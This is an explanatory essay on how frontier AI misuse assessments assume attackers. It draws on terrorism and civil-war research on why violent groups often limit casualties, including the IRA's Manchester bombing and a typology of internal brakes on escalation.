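# Restrained and maximizing adversaries in AI misuse threat assessments

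## What does an AI misuse assessment assume about the attacker?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the wishes of the company that built it. Before releasing a new model, developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems now try to estimate how much it could help someone cause such harm. They concentrate on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials. They use the results to decide which requests the model should refuse, who can use it and sometimes whether to release it.

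Any AI misuse assessment has to make some assumptions about the attacker. It often assumes a *maximizing adversary*, who chooses whatever option causes the most harm, usually the most deaths. Many violent groups do not behave like this. A *restrained adversary* chooses to do less harm than they could, because more would damage their own aims or values. For example, a separatist movement might have the means to kill hundreds of people but attack only empty buildings, because it would lose local support if it killed residents.

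### One assessment from start to finish

In April 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper deals only with severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which contains the company's operating rules, follows much the same steps with firmer definitions. Suppose the lab wants to know whether a new model would help an amateur carry out a biological attack.

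An AI misuse assessment starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might attack, why, with what resources and by what route to harm. Shah and colleagues borrow this practice from cybersecurity and explicitly include the attackers' motivations. They want realistic descriptions of the most plausible routes and the damage expected from each. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) describes a biological attack as a chain that starts with someone's malicious or misguided intention and passes through several stages of technical work before anyone is harmed. A model might help a great deal at one stage and not at all at the next.

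The developer uses the threat model to decide where to set the *threshold*, the level of capability or harm at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. Google's current CBRN threshold concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. *Expected harm* is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over all outcomes. Such wording is hard to measure, and Shah and colleagues admit that a phrase like "meaningfully increases" needs a great deal of threat modelling before anyone can design a test for it.

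*Dangerous-capability evaluations* test whether an AI system can perform, or help people perform, tasks that could lead to severe harm. Asking an amateur to build a weapon would be unethical, so evaluators use substitutes. They set the model multiple-choice questions, have experts score its free-form answers or give it multi-step tasks to complete on its own. They also try to draw out its full ability, using about as much extra training and clever prompting as a motivated attacker would. Epoch AI's *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk* points to physical bottlenecks that these tests arguably miss, and to developers' secrecy about their methods, which makes the scores hard for outsiders to interpret.

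A high score still does not show that the model helps an attacker more than a search engine would. To show that, the evaluator has to estimate *uplift*, which is how much AI increases an attacker's chance of success, or the harm done, compared with the tools already available. The usual method is a trial in which some participants have the model and others do not. Peppin and colleagues point out that an early 2023 study lacked a comparison group. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, added one and found no significant difference, though with models that are now very old. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices with several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet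 search.

Uplift can also take the form of more attacks, with no single attack any worse. For cybercrime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as a ratio:

Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × number of attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker without AI × number of attackers without AI)

If AI doubled the number of attempts each attacker made and increased the number of attackers by half, total attempts would triple. The number of attackers depends partly on skill, since AI lets less skilled people take part, and partly on how many people want to attack.

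The developer then compares its results with the threshold. Google treats a model that reaches no threshold as an acceptable risk. If a model does reach one, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, limits access to vetted customers and protects its weights (the files a thief would need to run it). Zhang gives the example of Anthropic, which kept its Mythos model from general release because of its cyber capabilities. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then tries to get past these safeguards. Shah and colleagues would give this team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might work at the problem for much longer. The process ends in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is low enough.

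### Capability and intent

An attack requires someone who can carry it out and wants to. The US Department of Homeland Security separates ability from intent in its definitions, which are reproduced in a textbook's *Appendix E Glossary*. It defines a capability as the "means" to accomplish an objective, and an adversary as someone who carries out harmful activities or intends to. Research on terrorism makes a similar distinction. According to *Danger Zone*, a primer from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, most of that research treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and the simplest formula in use multiplies the probability of an attack by its severity.

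Model evaluations help estimate only part of that product, namely how likely an attempt is to succeed and how bad a success could be. They do not show whether anyone will make the attempt. A model that answers every virology question correctly gets the same score whether a thousand people would like to misuse it or nobody would.

Google considers attackers' intent at two points in its process. Threat modellers consider motivation at the start. The tests that follow measure capability. After a model has reached a threshold, reviewers may consider whether past data suggest a high or low likelihood of attempted misuse, and ask for stronger or weaker safeguards accordingly.

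Other developers' published safety policies also describe attackers mostly by skill and resources, according to Zhang, who collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' policies. Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and Meta to "low and moderate skill actors". The coding company Magic specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Some policies name only a category, such as "terrorists", and others do not describe the attacker at all.

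Zhang proposes a standard attacker profile with six attributes, all of them capacities by design: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The worked examples include a radicalized graduate researcher and a small criminal gang after money. The prose descriptions give their motives, but the coded profiles leave them out, except that the gang's wish for a quick payoff shortens its time horizon. This is a limitation, because Zhang's argument for profiles applies equally to aims. If nobody can interpret a test result without knowing how skilled the assumed attacker was, they also need to know what the attacker was trying to do. An attacker who wants thousands of deaths would ask a model for different things than one who wants to close a port for a week, so a test built around one of them may miss the other entirely.

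In practice, an evaluator who tests for severe harm has already assumed an attacker who would cause it, whether or not the threat model describes such a person. In the 2023 study mentioned above, groups of students with no scientific training explored how chatbots might help with a biological attack, including, according to Peppin and colleagues, how to cause "maximum harm". The imagined attacker therefore had little ability but extreme aims. Such an attacker is possible, and CBRN assessments often assume one, but that assumption is the evaluator's choice.

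### Why an attack may kill few people

Casualty figures are easy to misread when used as evidence of what attackers want. If an armed group attacks a government building and nobody dies, there are at least four possible explanations.

The group may have wanted to cause deaths but lacked the skill, materials or people to do so. Uplift studies address this explanation, inability, most directly, because the next attack might kill people if the group had better help.

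A group that held back may have been able and willing to kill, but afraid of the consequences. This kind of deterrence works through the attacker's beliefs. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis stresses that it depends on what costs an opponent is thought capable of inflicting and how likely the punishment seems. He adds that it can misfire when one side sees as a reward what the other intends as punishment. AI could weaken deterrence without making any weapon deadlier. Shah and colleagues list help with evading surveillance among the ways AI could upset existing protections, though they add that AI may also help those conducting the surveillance.

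A deliberately restrained group could have killed and expected to get away with it, but chose not to because the deaths would have lost it supporters or broken its own rules. Greater lethality is of little use to such a group as long as it keeps those aims. Restraint and deterrence are hard to separate in practice. A group that spares civilians because it fears reprisals against its own villages is responding to a threat and also protecting its cause, and it fits the definition of a restrained adversary. A useful question is whether the group would still spare civilians if the threat went away.

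Or the group may have had the means and the wish to kill, but failed because of bad luck. In that case, the lack of casualties is no guide to the next attempt.

*Danger Zone* cites a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that larger and more experienced groups were deadlier because they attacked more often. The severity of a single attack was independent of both size and experience. If means alone determined the death toll, we would expect larger and more experienced groups to kill more people per attack. Restraint could be part of the reason they did not, but so could chance, and headcount is only a rough measure of what a group can do.

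Assessments therefore need to treat limited aims and limited results separately. An attacker with unlimited aims can fail and kill nobody, while one with limited aims can kill many people unintentionally, for example by misjudging how many people are in a building or losing control of malicious software that spreads well beyond its target. *Controllability*, meaning how far an attacker can confine an attack's effects to the intended targets and scale, matters as much as motive. Restraint makes a very bad outcome less likely but does not rule it out.

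### The case for assuming the worst, and its price

A developer might reasonably leave motives out of the assessment and plan for the attacker who wants to do the most harm.

Intent is difficult to observe. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how British and American officials judged the intentions of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Political leaders interpreted the evidence through their existing beliefs and gave great weight to personal impressions. Intelligence agencies relied on counts of weapons, which they knew how to collect. These officials studied other governments over years and had diplomats and spies to help, while an AI developer is trying to anticipate strangers who may not have decided on anything yet.

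Intent can also change after the assessment, for example if a group splits or acquires a new leader. Shah and colleagues expect that greater destructive potential would increase the incentive to attack, so the technology itself may also change intent. The developer of a hosted model can respond by tightening its safeguards. Zhang emphasizes that the developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, cannot recall it. That developer's judgement at release therefore has to be right for every future user.

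An unnecessary safeguard frustrates legitimate users and slows useful work, but a missing one could, in the worst case, contribute to a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues argue that severe harms call for precaution because developers must prepare before there is clear evidence of the capabilities involved. Probabilities are of little help, since *Danger Zone* observes that the likelihood of an attack is typically an analyst's best guess or the output of a formula that hides its assumptions. Some critics add that attackers may pick a method because nobody expects it. The primer responds that attackers would first have to know what the defenders expect, and that a guess which analysts state openly and revise as data arrive is better than no estimate.

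However, the argument that a model safe against the worst attacker is safe against all others assumes that lesser attackers want only a smaller amount of the same help. They may want something else, such as a way to interrupt a service without hurting anyone or to avoid blame afterwards. A model could fail every test related to mass killing and still be very good at helping with these aims. The resulting harms may be considerably more likely, and an assessment that covers only catastrophe can leave them unmeasured. Google's 2026 framework partly addresses this with a lower CBRN tier for "significant but not severe harm", but it has no equivalent tier for cyberattacks.

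Shah and colleagues think that pushing a model harder in testing than any likely attacker would is probably too conservative, and a poor use of time that could go into other safety work. A similar objection could apply to assuming that attackers want as many deaths as possible, if such attackers turn out to be rare. But rare attackers can still account for most of the expected deaths. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide how far evidence of restraint should change what they test for and where they set their thresholds, given that some attackers will not hold back.

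## How often do violent groups kill fewer people than they could?

In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND, thought most terrorists would have little reason to use nuclear weapons, because they wanted a large audience rather than many deaths. He thought their power came from their ability to spread fear and gain publicity for a cause. Almost any act that people associated with the word "nuclear" would do that, so even a hoax might be useful to them.

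In a 1977 speech, *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins observed that terrorists had not yet done all the damage they could without nuclear weapons. He noted that they had rarely tried to kill large numbers of people, and that doing so could alienate the population. Such groups would have little use for more destructive power, whether from a nuclear weapon or from AI, but only if they really were holding back.

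Jenkins knew of no group that had tried to acquire nuclear material for a weapon, but he took little comfort from that, since a group might move in that direction without warning. He favoured heavy security because the consequences could be so serious.

### The "new terrorism" dispute

In *Catastrophe Update*, the journalist Judith Miller lists the groups that were prominent when Jenkins was writing: the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the Basque separatists of ETA, Italy's Red Brigades, Germany's Red Army Faction and a few Palestinian organizations. None of them had killed in large numbers. A decade later, Jenkins still thought that mass killing would not serve most terrorist groups (Los Angeles Times, 1985). However, he warned that tougher action against hijackers might make some groups more violent.

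In the 1990s Bruce Hoffman, also formerly of RAND, challenged the maxim by pointing to groups with religious motives. A group that believes it is carrying out a divine command needs public approval less, and may see everyone outside its faith as a legitimate target. The historian Walter Laqueur described a radical change in the character of terrorism, and Ian Lesser, another RAND analyst, thought much of the earlier research was obsolete. The 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway seemed to support their view, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 seemed to support it far more strongly.

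Sceptics such as the political scientist Martha Crenshaw thought the contrast was exaggerated, since some older groups had also killed indiscriminately and the newer ones also had political goals. *Is Islamist Terrorism More Dangerous?*, which combines a cross-national analysis with a case study of Iraq after the 2003 invasion, supports part of this argument. Casualty rates varied widely among Islamist groups. Some had concrete aims, such as changing a government, and functioned much like secular national-liberation movements. The deadlier ones belonged to the global al-Qaeda network and had more abstract, universal aims. A group's goals are therefore more informative than its religion for threat modelling.

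Jenkins later moved some way towards Hoffman's view. In 1996 he still maintained, in *Threat of Nuclear Terrorism Is Minimal*, that terrorists could have killed many more people with weapons they had possessed for decades, but chose not to. After September 11, he wrote in *The New Age of Terrorism* that many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people dead" as well as a lot of people watching. The worst incidents had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001. He thought the old constraints had given way as conflicts dragged on, squeamish members dropped out, groups needed higher body counts to make headlines, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political agendas.

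The revision was only partial. Jenkins added that some terrorists still operated below their capacity, and that even the most fanatical jihadists argued about whether Muslim casualties were acceptable and whether beheadings were counterproductive. He also criticized how analysts' methods had changed. Analysts had once started from an enemy's intentions and capabilities, but after 2001 they increasingly started from a weakness, such as an unprotected port, and imagined a terrorist exploiting it in the worst possible way. A possible scenario could then come to seem probable, and eventually imminent.

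### How many attacks kill nobody?

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) is the largest public record of terrorist attacks. It covers attacks by non-state groups and individuals since 1970 and is compiled from news reports by START, a research consortium led by the University of Maryland. The World Economic Forum's *Top five myths about terrorism* (2013) used the GTD to report that more than half of all attacks had killed nobody. The New York Times' *How Many Die in a Typical Terror Attack?* (2016) reported the same of the 140,000 attacks then in the database.

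The share of attacks that kill nobody varies widely by year and place. START's *Overview* (2017) covers 2016, a particularly violent year with more than 13,400 attacks. About 45% killed nobody, 24% killed one person and 2% killed more than 25, though fatality data were missing for 6%. In Southeast Asia, 63% killed nobody. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) puts the share at 84% for the 64 attacks in the United States in 2019, excluding attackers' deaths.

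Attacks have become deadlier over the long run. Erin Miller, who managed the database, told The New York Times that terrorists in the 1970s and 1980s put more emphasis on symbolic events and often phoned in a warning. In an early release of the GTD, 1% of attacks had killed 25 or more people, about half the 2016 rate, according to Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths*. *Evolution of Global Terrorism* (LaFree and Dugan, 2018) found that total attacks and fatal attacks both peaked in 2014, the last year of its data, which began in 1970. Islamic State carried out five of the 20 deadliest attacks in that period.

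More recent figures come from a different database, TerrorismTracker, so they are not directly comparable. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) reports 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025, an average of just under two deaths per attack. Only one attack killed more than 100 people, compared with five in 2024. A few very deadly attacks can raise the average well above the toll of a typical attack.

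These percentages describe attacks, but assessing AI misuse also requires information about attackers. A few active groups can account for most of the attacks. In Nepal, attacks doubled to 200 in 2019, largely because one Maoist faction was targeting telecommunications. According to START, 98% of the attacks in Nepal killed nobody, and the perpetrators did not intend to injure anyone. A campaign like this adds scores of non-lethal attacks to the database but is evidence of only one organization's preferences.

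### Which groups kill?

Two studies from 2008 instead use the organization as the unit of analysis. In *The Nature of the Beast*, Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) examined why some of 395 terrorist organizations killed more people than others between 1998 and 2005. They used a negative binomial model, a type of regression suited to counts in which most values are low and a few are very high. Organizations killed more people if they were large, controlled territory, had many alliances with other groups or held certain ideologies. Their age, their state sponsorship, and their home country's political system and wealth made no significant difference.

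In the companion study, *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak*, Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) examined why some groups kill nobody. They found that leftists, anarchists and environmentalists were far less likely to kill than groups with religious ideologies, while large and well-connected groups were more likely to kill. They also identified "dilettantism" as a factor, meaning that some groups were never serious enough about terrorism to become lethal.

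Low death tolls therefore depend on both aims and means, not on restraint alone. Size and alliances are at least partly measures of capability, and some small groups that killed nobody might have killed if they had been able to. Ideology is closer to a measure of aims, but it is still indirect, since an environmentalist group may avoid killing on principle or because it attracts members with no experience of violence. Dilettantes pose a different problem for AI assessments, because easier access to expert help might make a half-hearted group more dangerous, or its members might lose interest anyway.

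Rebel groups in civil wars offer better evidence of restraint, because a group that can fight an army can usually kill unarmed civilians. In *Violence and Restraint in Civil War*, Stanton recorded whether each of 103 rebel groups that fought between 1989 and 2010 used any of four severe forms of violence against civilians. About 30% carried out massacres, 29% bombed populated public places, 27% burned homes and crops, and 11% forcibly expelled people from territory. Nearly 42% did none of these things, compared with 49% of the governments fighting in the same wars.

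The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia, one of the groups Stanton classes as restrained, still punished suspected informers and sometimes executed them. But it targeted individuals, not whole families or villages. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey, by contrast, announced in 1993 that it would attack tourist and economic targets, and then bombed hotels, shops and bus stations for several years.

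The rebel data are limited evidence about AI misuse because these groups had territory, soldiers and long campaigns, which most attackers in AI threat models lack. Forty-two percent is also a proportion of groups, not of violence. The data do show that restraint is common among organizations with ample means to kill, so weakness cannot explain it.

### Telling restraint from inability

The first PKK bombings after the 1993 announcement wounded 26 civilians, and Stanton mentions no deaths. A database that recorded only deaths would treat these bombings the same as an attack on an empty building, even though the group had publicly said it intended to attack places full of people.

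Some invented numbers show how little a low death toll reveals. Suppose half of all attackers are restrained, and 90% of their attacks kill nobody. The other half want to kill, but 60% of their attacks kill nobody either, because the attackers are incompetent or unlucky. Both types attack equally often. After an attack with no deaths, the probability that the attacker was restrained is:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

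The attack has raised the estimated probability that the attacker is restrained only from 50% to 60%. An act is useful evidence of restraint when attackers who want deaths would seldom do it. Suppose that restrained attackers give a clear warning before half of their attacks, and attackers who want deaths before only 2%. A warning would then raise the estimate from 50% to about 96%.

The first thing to look for is evidence that a group can kill many people. If it has done so on one occasion and spares people on another with similar means, inability is a poor explanation for the difference. But capacity alone does not show why the group killed fewer people, since it might have feared retaliation or tried to kill more and failed.

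A warning is stronger evidence because it gives the police time to find the device and increases the attacker's risk of arrest. Some warnings come too late or are too inaccurate to work. An attacker may also give warnings mainly to increase disruption, since a telephone call can empty a city centre whether or not there is a bomb. But someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would not normally help the police evacuate the area.

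Target choice can be almost as informative. In South Asia in 2016, START recorded 57 attacks on telecommunications and utilities, none of which killed anyone. It notes that attackers typically choose these targets to damage property and interrupt services. But unstaffed equipment is also easy to attack, so a weak group that wants to kill people might start there. A strong group that repeatedly passes over crowded targets therefore provides better evidence of restraint than a weak group that does so once.

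Internal orders are direct evidence of what a group's leaders intend, particularly if they never meant outsiders to read them. Stanton treats restraint as a deliberate effort that includes planning operations to limit harm, training fighters to distinguish civilians from soldiers and disciplining those who abuse civilians. Such rules and punishments are among a group's internal brakes, the practices by which members limit their own group's violence. But orders are hard to obtain, and fighters may disobey them.

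Apologies are the weakest evidence of restraint. They are easy to make, come after the attack and may be aimed at supporters who disliked the result. An apology is more convincing if the group then changes its targets or punishes the people responsible.

Burkina Faso shows why it helps to combine these tests. Civilian casualties of terrorism there fell by 84% in 2025, although the average attack became deadlier. The Institute for Economics & Peace believes that jihadists in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, are attacking civilians less because they want to win support and consolidate territory. Restraint is a reasonable explanation, since the groups clearly have the capacity to kill and their targets have changed. But they have also imposed economic blockades on major cities, which can cause severe hardship that is largely absent from counts of attacks and deaths. The restraint may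 also last only as long as the groups need local support.

### The Manchester bomb

On Saturday, June 15, 1996, the IRA bombed the centre of Manchester, England. Callers using a recognized codeword had given warnings about 90 minutes earlier, and the police evacuated roughly 75,000 people. The explosion killed nobody, but it injured more than 200 people, many of them hit by flying glass, and wrecked much of the city's main shopping district. The cost is usually estimated at about £700 million, and insurers paid out over £400 million.

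The IRA was clearly capable of killing many people at once. It had killed 18 British soldiers in a single ambush at Warrenpoint in 1979, and a large explosion among Saturday shoppers could have killed far more. But the IRA gave a warning early enough for an evacuation and used a code that the police would take seriously, which strongly suggests restraint.

The IRA's choice of target is more ambiguous evidence of restraint than its warning. The group wanted to cause economic damage and put pressure on the British government, but it could have chosen an industrial site or a quieter time. Instead, it attacked a place where people's safety depended on how quickly the police could move them. A few days later, the IRA admitted responsibility and expressed regret for the civilian injuries, which is consistent with restraint but adds little to the evidence from the warning. Without seeing the IRA's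 private orders, outsiders cannot tell how many deaths its leaders were prepared to accept.

The IRA was probably trying to avoid mass civilian deaths while causing a great deal of other harm, but it had only partial control over the result. It also gave a warning before it bombed London's Docklands in February of the same year, and that explosion killed two men. Assessors who treated restrained attackers as harmless would have been wrong about both attacks, and counting only deaths would have given the Manchester bombing a score of zero.

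### Does killing civilians work?

If killing civilians damages a group's cause, restraint serves the group's interest and should be common. The political scientist Max Abrahms has made the best-known case that killing civilians does cause such damage. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), he examined 28 groups that the US State Department classed as foreign terrorist organizations and identified 42 policy goals among them. The groups achieved these goals only 7% of the time, and those that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed.

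The sample was small and consisted of groups that the US government regarded as enemies. Abrahms's larger follow-up study, *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (2012), compared 125 campaigns by non-state groups. Governments made concessions significantly less often to campaigns against civilians than to campaigns against military targets. Abrahms argues that this is because people infer what attackers want from what they do. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society and sees no point in making concessions.

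One serious objection is that weakness may explain both the killing and the failure, since weak or losing groups may turn to civilian targets because they cannot defeat soldiers. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), Virginia Page Fortna compared rebel groups that used terrorism in civil wars with those that did not. The groups that used it were less likely to achieve their political aims, even after Fortna accounted for which kinds of groups chose terrorism. But their wars lasted longer, which suggests that terrorism may help an organization survive.

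Other critics question how success is measured. Few armed groups of any kind achieve their full demands, so a group may be satisfied with much less. Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) used monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010 and found that rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to take part in negotiations and received more concessions. Reed Wood and Jacob Kathman's *Too Much of a Bad Thing?* (2014) found that killing more civilians made a negotiated settlement more likely up to a point, then less likely.

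The effect may also depend on what the government does. Stanton (2020), in *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes*, found that rebels who spared civilians were more likely to secure a favourable outcome when the government was committing abuses. The contrast helped them win diplomatic support from Western governments, which then pressured the abusive government. Restraint gives rebels less of an advantage when the government is also restrained.

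These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a group can gain a place in negotiations, or survive another ten years, without ever getting what it was fighting for. Thomas's results are the strongest challenge to Abrahms, since leaders who care about the next round of talks may have good reason to attack civilians. But none of this research suggests that a group with political demands benefits from killing as many people as possible. If Wood and Kathman are right, such a group has an incentive to kill some civilians and then stop, so it is dangerous but not a maximizing adversary.

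A group's behaviour also depends on what its leaders believe works, and they may be wrong. The argument does not apply to attackers with nothing to negotiate, including some lone actors who want to kill for the sake of killing.

### Abandoned plots and other gaps

Databases of attacks omit most of the decisions that would show restraint. The GTD includes attacks that failed, but not plots that never reached an attempt. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that between 2022 and 2025 security services foiled 68% of terrorist plots involving only adults and 97% of those involving a minor. Some of the foiled plotters may have wanted mass casualties, so a record of completed attacks could make attackers look more restrained than they are.

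Decisions to reject a very deadly attack create the opposite bias, because they usually leave no public trace. Researchers sometimes learn of them from trials, memoirs or captured documents, but these come from an unrepresentative set of groups. The total number of abandoned plots is unknown, so researchers cannot calculate what proportion of opportunities for mass killing attackers have turned down.

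START reports that information about the perpetrator was available for only 66% of attacks in 2019. Without knowing who carried out an attack, an analyst cannot check what else the group has done or whether it could have killed more people. START also describes its counts for countries such as Syria and Yemen as conservative because independent reporting there is limited. Small attacks with no casualties are probably the easiest to miss, so the true share of attacks that kill nobody may be higher than the share in the database.

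For AI assessments, the most important gap in the data is why plotters gave up. The data omit both plotters who decided that killing hundreds of people was wrong and plotters who found the technical work too difficult, but only the second group would have had much use for an AI model's help.

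## Why do groups hold back, and when does restraint fail?

An assessor needs to know why a group holds back to judge whether its restraint will last. A group that spares civilians because it hopes to win an election may stop if it loses, while one that believes killing them is a sin may still spare them. *Restraint in Terrorist Groups and Radical Milieus* (Busher and Bjørgo, 2020) counts both as restraint, along with holding back for fear of failure or a government crackdown. It classes a plot foiled by the police as the result of an external brake. Fear of the police becomes restraint once members conclude for themselves that some attacks are too risky or would backfire, and change their plans.

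### Five kinds of internal brake

Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2018) developed a widely used typology of internal brakes in *The internal brakes on violent escalation*. They looked for moments when members of a militant movement argued against more violence, tried to stop it as it happened or criticized it afterwards, and sorted these practices by the reasoning behind them. After fifteen rounds of revision, they had five brakes, divided into 20 narrower ones.

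The researchers wanted categories that would work for very different groups, so they chose three movements that differed sharply in ideology and level of violence. The jihadi scene, in Britain and internationally between 2001 and 2016, included people who promoted mass killing. The British extreme right of the 1990s fought its opponents in the street but rarely killed anyone. The UK animal liberation movement, from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s, damaged property and intimidated people but seldom attacked them physically. The evidence included court transcripts, leaders' statements and private letters, activists' memoirs, movement magazines and a few interviews.

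Strategic brakes come from doubt that more violence would succeed or fear of its consequences. Veterans of Algeria's civil war warned other jihadis that excessive violence would lose them public support. The British National Party (BNP), an extreme-right party, turned away from street fighting partly because its members came to believe they could not beat their anti-fascist opponents. Winning a council seat in 1993 also gave them exaggerated hopes of electoral success. In the early 1980s, animal liberation activists briefly replaced secret raids on laboratories with mass daytime invasions, which they thought would build public support, but they returned to secret raids after the police made mass arrests. Strategic brakes can weaken quickly if a less violent approach stops working.

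Moral restraint rests on beliefs about when violence is right and who deserves it. In 2013, al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, issued guidelines barring his followers from attacking certain categories of people except under specific conditions. Moral arguments can also remove restraint. Some animal liberation activists justified destroying property and intimidating people by claiming a higher duty to save animals from imminent death.

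Ego-maintenance brakes depend on members' image of their own group. Members may see nothing wrong with a tactic and still feel that people like them don't use it. Animal liberation activists compared themselves with Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr., and their accounts of raids emphasized their care not to hurt anyone. After an arson attack on a pub endangered lives, the Animal Liberation Front's supporters' group withheld the money it usually gave to activists facing trial. No similar attacks followed, though the sanction may not have been the reason. Some young British jihadis recoiled at Islamic State's execution videos and began to question whether it was the just vanguard they had imagined.

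Out-group brakes apply when members stop treating everyone outside the movement as one enemy. The BNP and its anti-fascist opponents both claimed to champion the working class, so each had a reason not to attack the other's ordinary supporters. Some extreme-right activists distinguished far-left street fighters from people who only sold far-left newspapers, and had a moral crisis after attacking the sellers. Al-Qaeda's leaders objected when their commander in Iraq treated whole sects as legitimate targets.

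Organizational brakes come from how a group is set up, such as what it trains for, who joins it and where its members can argue. As the BNP turned to elections, it lost some of its best street fighters and attracted people less inclined to fight, which would have made it hard to return to street violence. Moderate animal liberation activists used a movement magazine, *Arkangel*, to criticize violent tactics. Infighting can also limit violence against outsiders. Combat 18, which the BNP had originally formed to defend itself against anti-fascists, became so absorbed in a feud that it turned its violence on its own members, one of whom was murdered.

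The mix of brakes varied across the three movements. Moral objections and concern about public support were the most frequent in the jihadi material. On the extreme right, strategic brakes were more evident than moral ones. Self-image mattered more in the animal liberation movement than in the other two.

The typology describes what people did to limit violence, but it cannot establish whether their efforts worked. Busher and colleagues searched for examples of braking, so they do not know how common each brake is or how much violence there would have been without it. Public condemnations are also easier to find than private decisions, and some are probably insincere. *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019), the project's longer report, warns against using the typology as a checklist for estimating risk. Frequent arguments against escalation may mean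 that a group has strong limits, but they may also mean that a growing number of members want to break them.

### Near the attack and far from it

Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021), in *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail*, add an account of when brakes operate. They distinguish four settings:

- **Movement building**, which includes speeches, publications and general debates about aims and rules
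- **Action planning**, when members choose targets and decide who does what
- **The situation itself**, when members are carrying out the plan
- **The immediate aftermath**, when members react to violence that went further than usual

Restraint in one setting can carry over to another. In an online group of British jihadi sympathizers, members debated in general terms whom it was legitimate to kill. Some recoiled when Islamic State murdered Alan Henning, a British aid worker. When several of them began planning an attack in London, they concentrated on the police and armed forces rather than the general public. The debate may have redirected the violence without preventing it, so an assessor would have to record both restraint and a terrorist plot.

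Restraint can also appear at the last moment. In 1984 Kerry Noble, a leading figure in an American extremist group, was about to bomb a church in Kansas City because he regarded it as a "gay church". He hesitated, looked around, saw the people there as no different from himself and abandoned the plan. Nobody would have predicted this from his group's publications.

Busher and colleagues found a particularly large number of brakes after groups had escalated. In 1989 extreme-right activists attacked a meeting at a library in south London and put 17 people in hospital. Most of those at the meeting were women, and one attacker's shame eventually led him to leave the movement and help its opponents. Animal liberation activists filled their magazines with condemnation after bombings in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, and nobody in the movement used that type of device again. As with apologies, a movement's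 later actions are better evidence than its condemnation. But restraint that develops only after an attack comes too late to protect the victims of that attack.

The 2021 framework also describes four ways brakes produce restraint. Leaders can make rules and punish people who break them. Members can persuade each other to see the struggle differently, for example as an election campaign instead of a street war. A group can avoid acquiring the means for greater violence. And members with doubts may need a way to back down without losing face. Ellefsen and Busher (2020), in *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, studied a campaign in which many activists had become afraid of prosecution. Talk of building public support let them endorse milder tactics without admitting fear.

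AI most directly affects a group's means. A group that never developed the skills for a more destructive attack would need time and effort to acquire them if it changed its mind, and a capable model could shorten that delay.

Rules against violence often fail because they are conditional. Leaders may permit violence only in self-defence, or only as a last resort, and say that the time has not come. This helps them keep impatient members, but those members can then argue that the condition has been met. Al-Muhajiroun, a British jihadi movement, had avoided direct links with terrorism partly because illegal activity would have threatened its freedom to preach. After Islamic State declared a caliphate in 2014, Al-Muhajiroun's activists argued that a religious authority now existed to sanction violence, and they publicly embraced Islamic State.

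Discipline can also backfire. When the BNP's leaders banned Combat 18, moderates lost what influence they had over it, and it became more violent.

### The Provisional IRA and the hope of a settlement

The Provisional IRA is a useful test because it had shown for decades that it could sustain an armed campaign. Dowling (2024), in *Pulling the Brakes on Political Violence*, used the typology to explain why it limited its violence before and after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the settlement that largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland. Dowling identifies seven important developments:

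- a weaker capacity to continue the campaign
- falling popular support
- new political opportunities
- the need to keep non-violent allies
- softer boundaries between the IRA and its opponents
- the process of giving up weapons
- more room for peaceful activism within the wider movement

A threat assessment should not treat all seven developments as restraint. A weaker capacity to fight is partly inability, which better tools could reverse. Support, political opportunities and allies gave the IRA strategic reasons to stop, but these depended on people outside the organization. The IRA's 1994 ceasefire ended with the Docklands bomb in February 1996, after the IRA accused the British government of obstructing talks. It declared another in July 1997, when its political allies in Sinn Féin had a route into negotiations. This suggests that the hope of a settlement mattered a great deal, but the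 seven developments overlapped too much for one case to show which mattered most.

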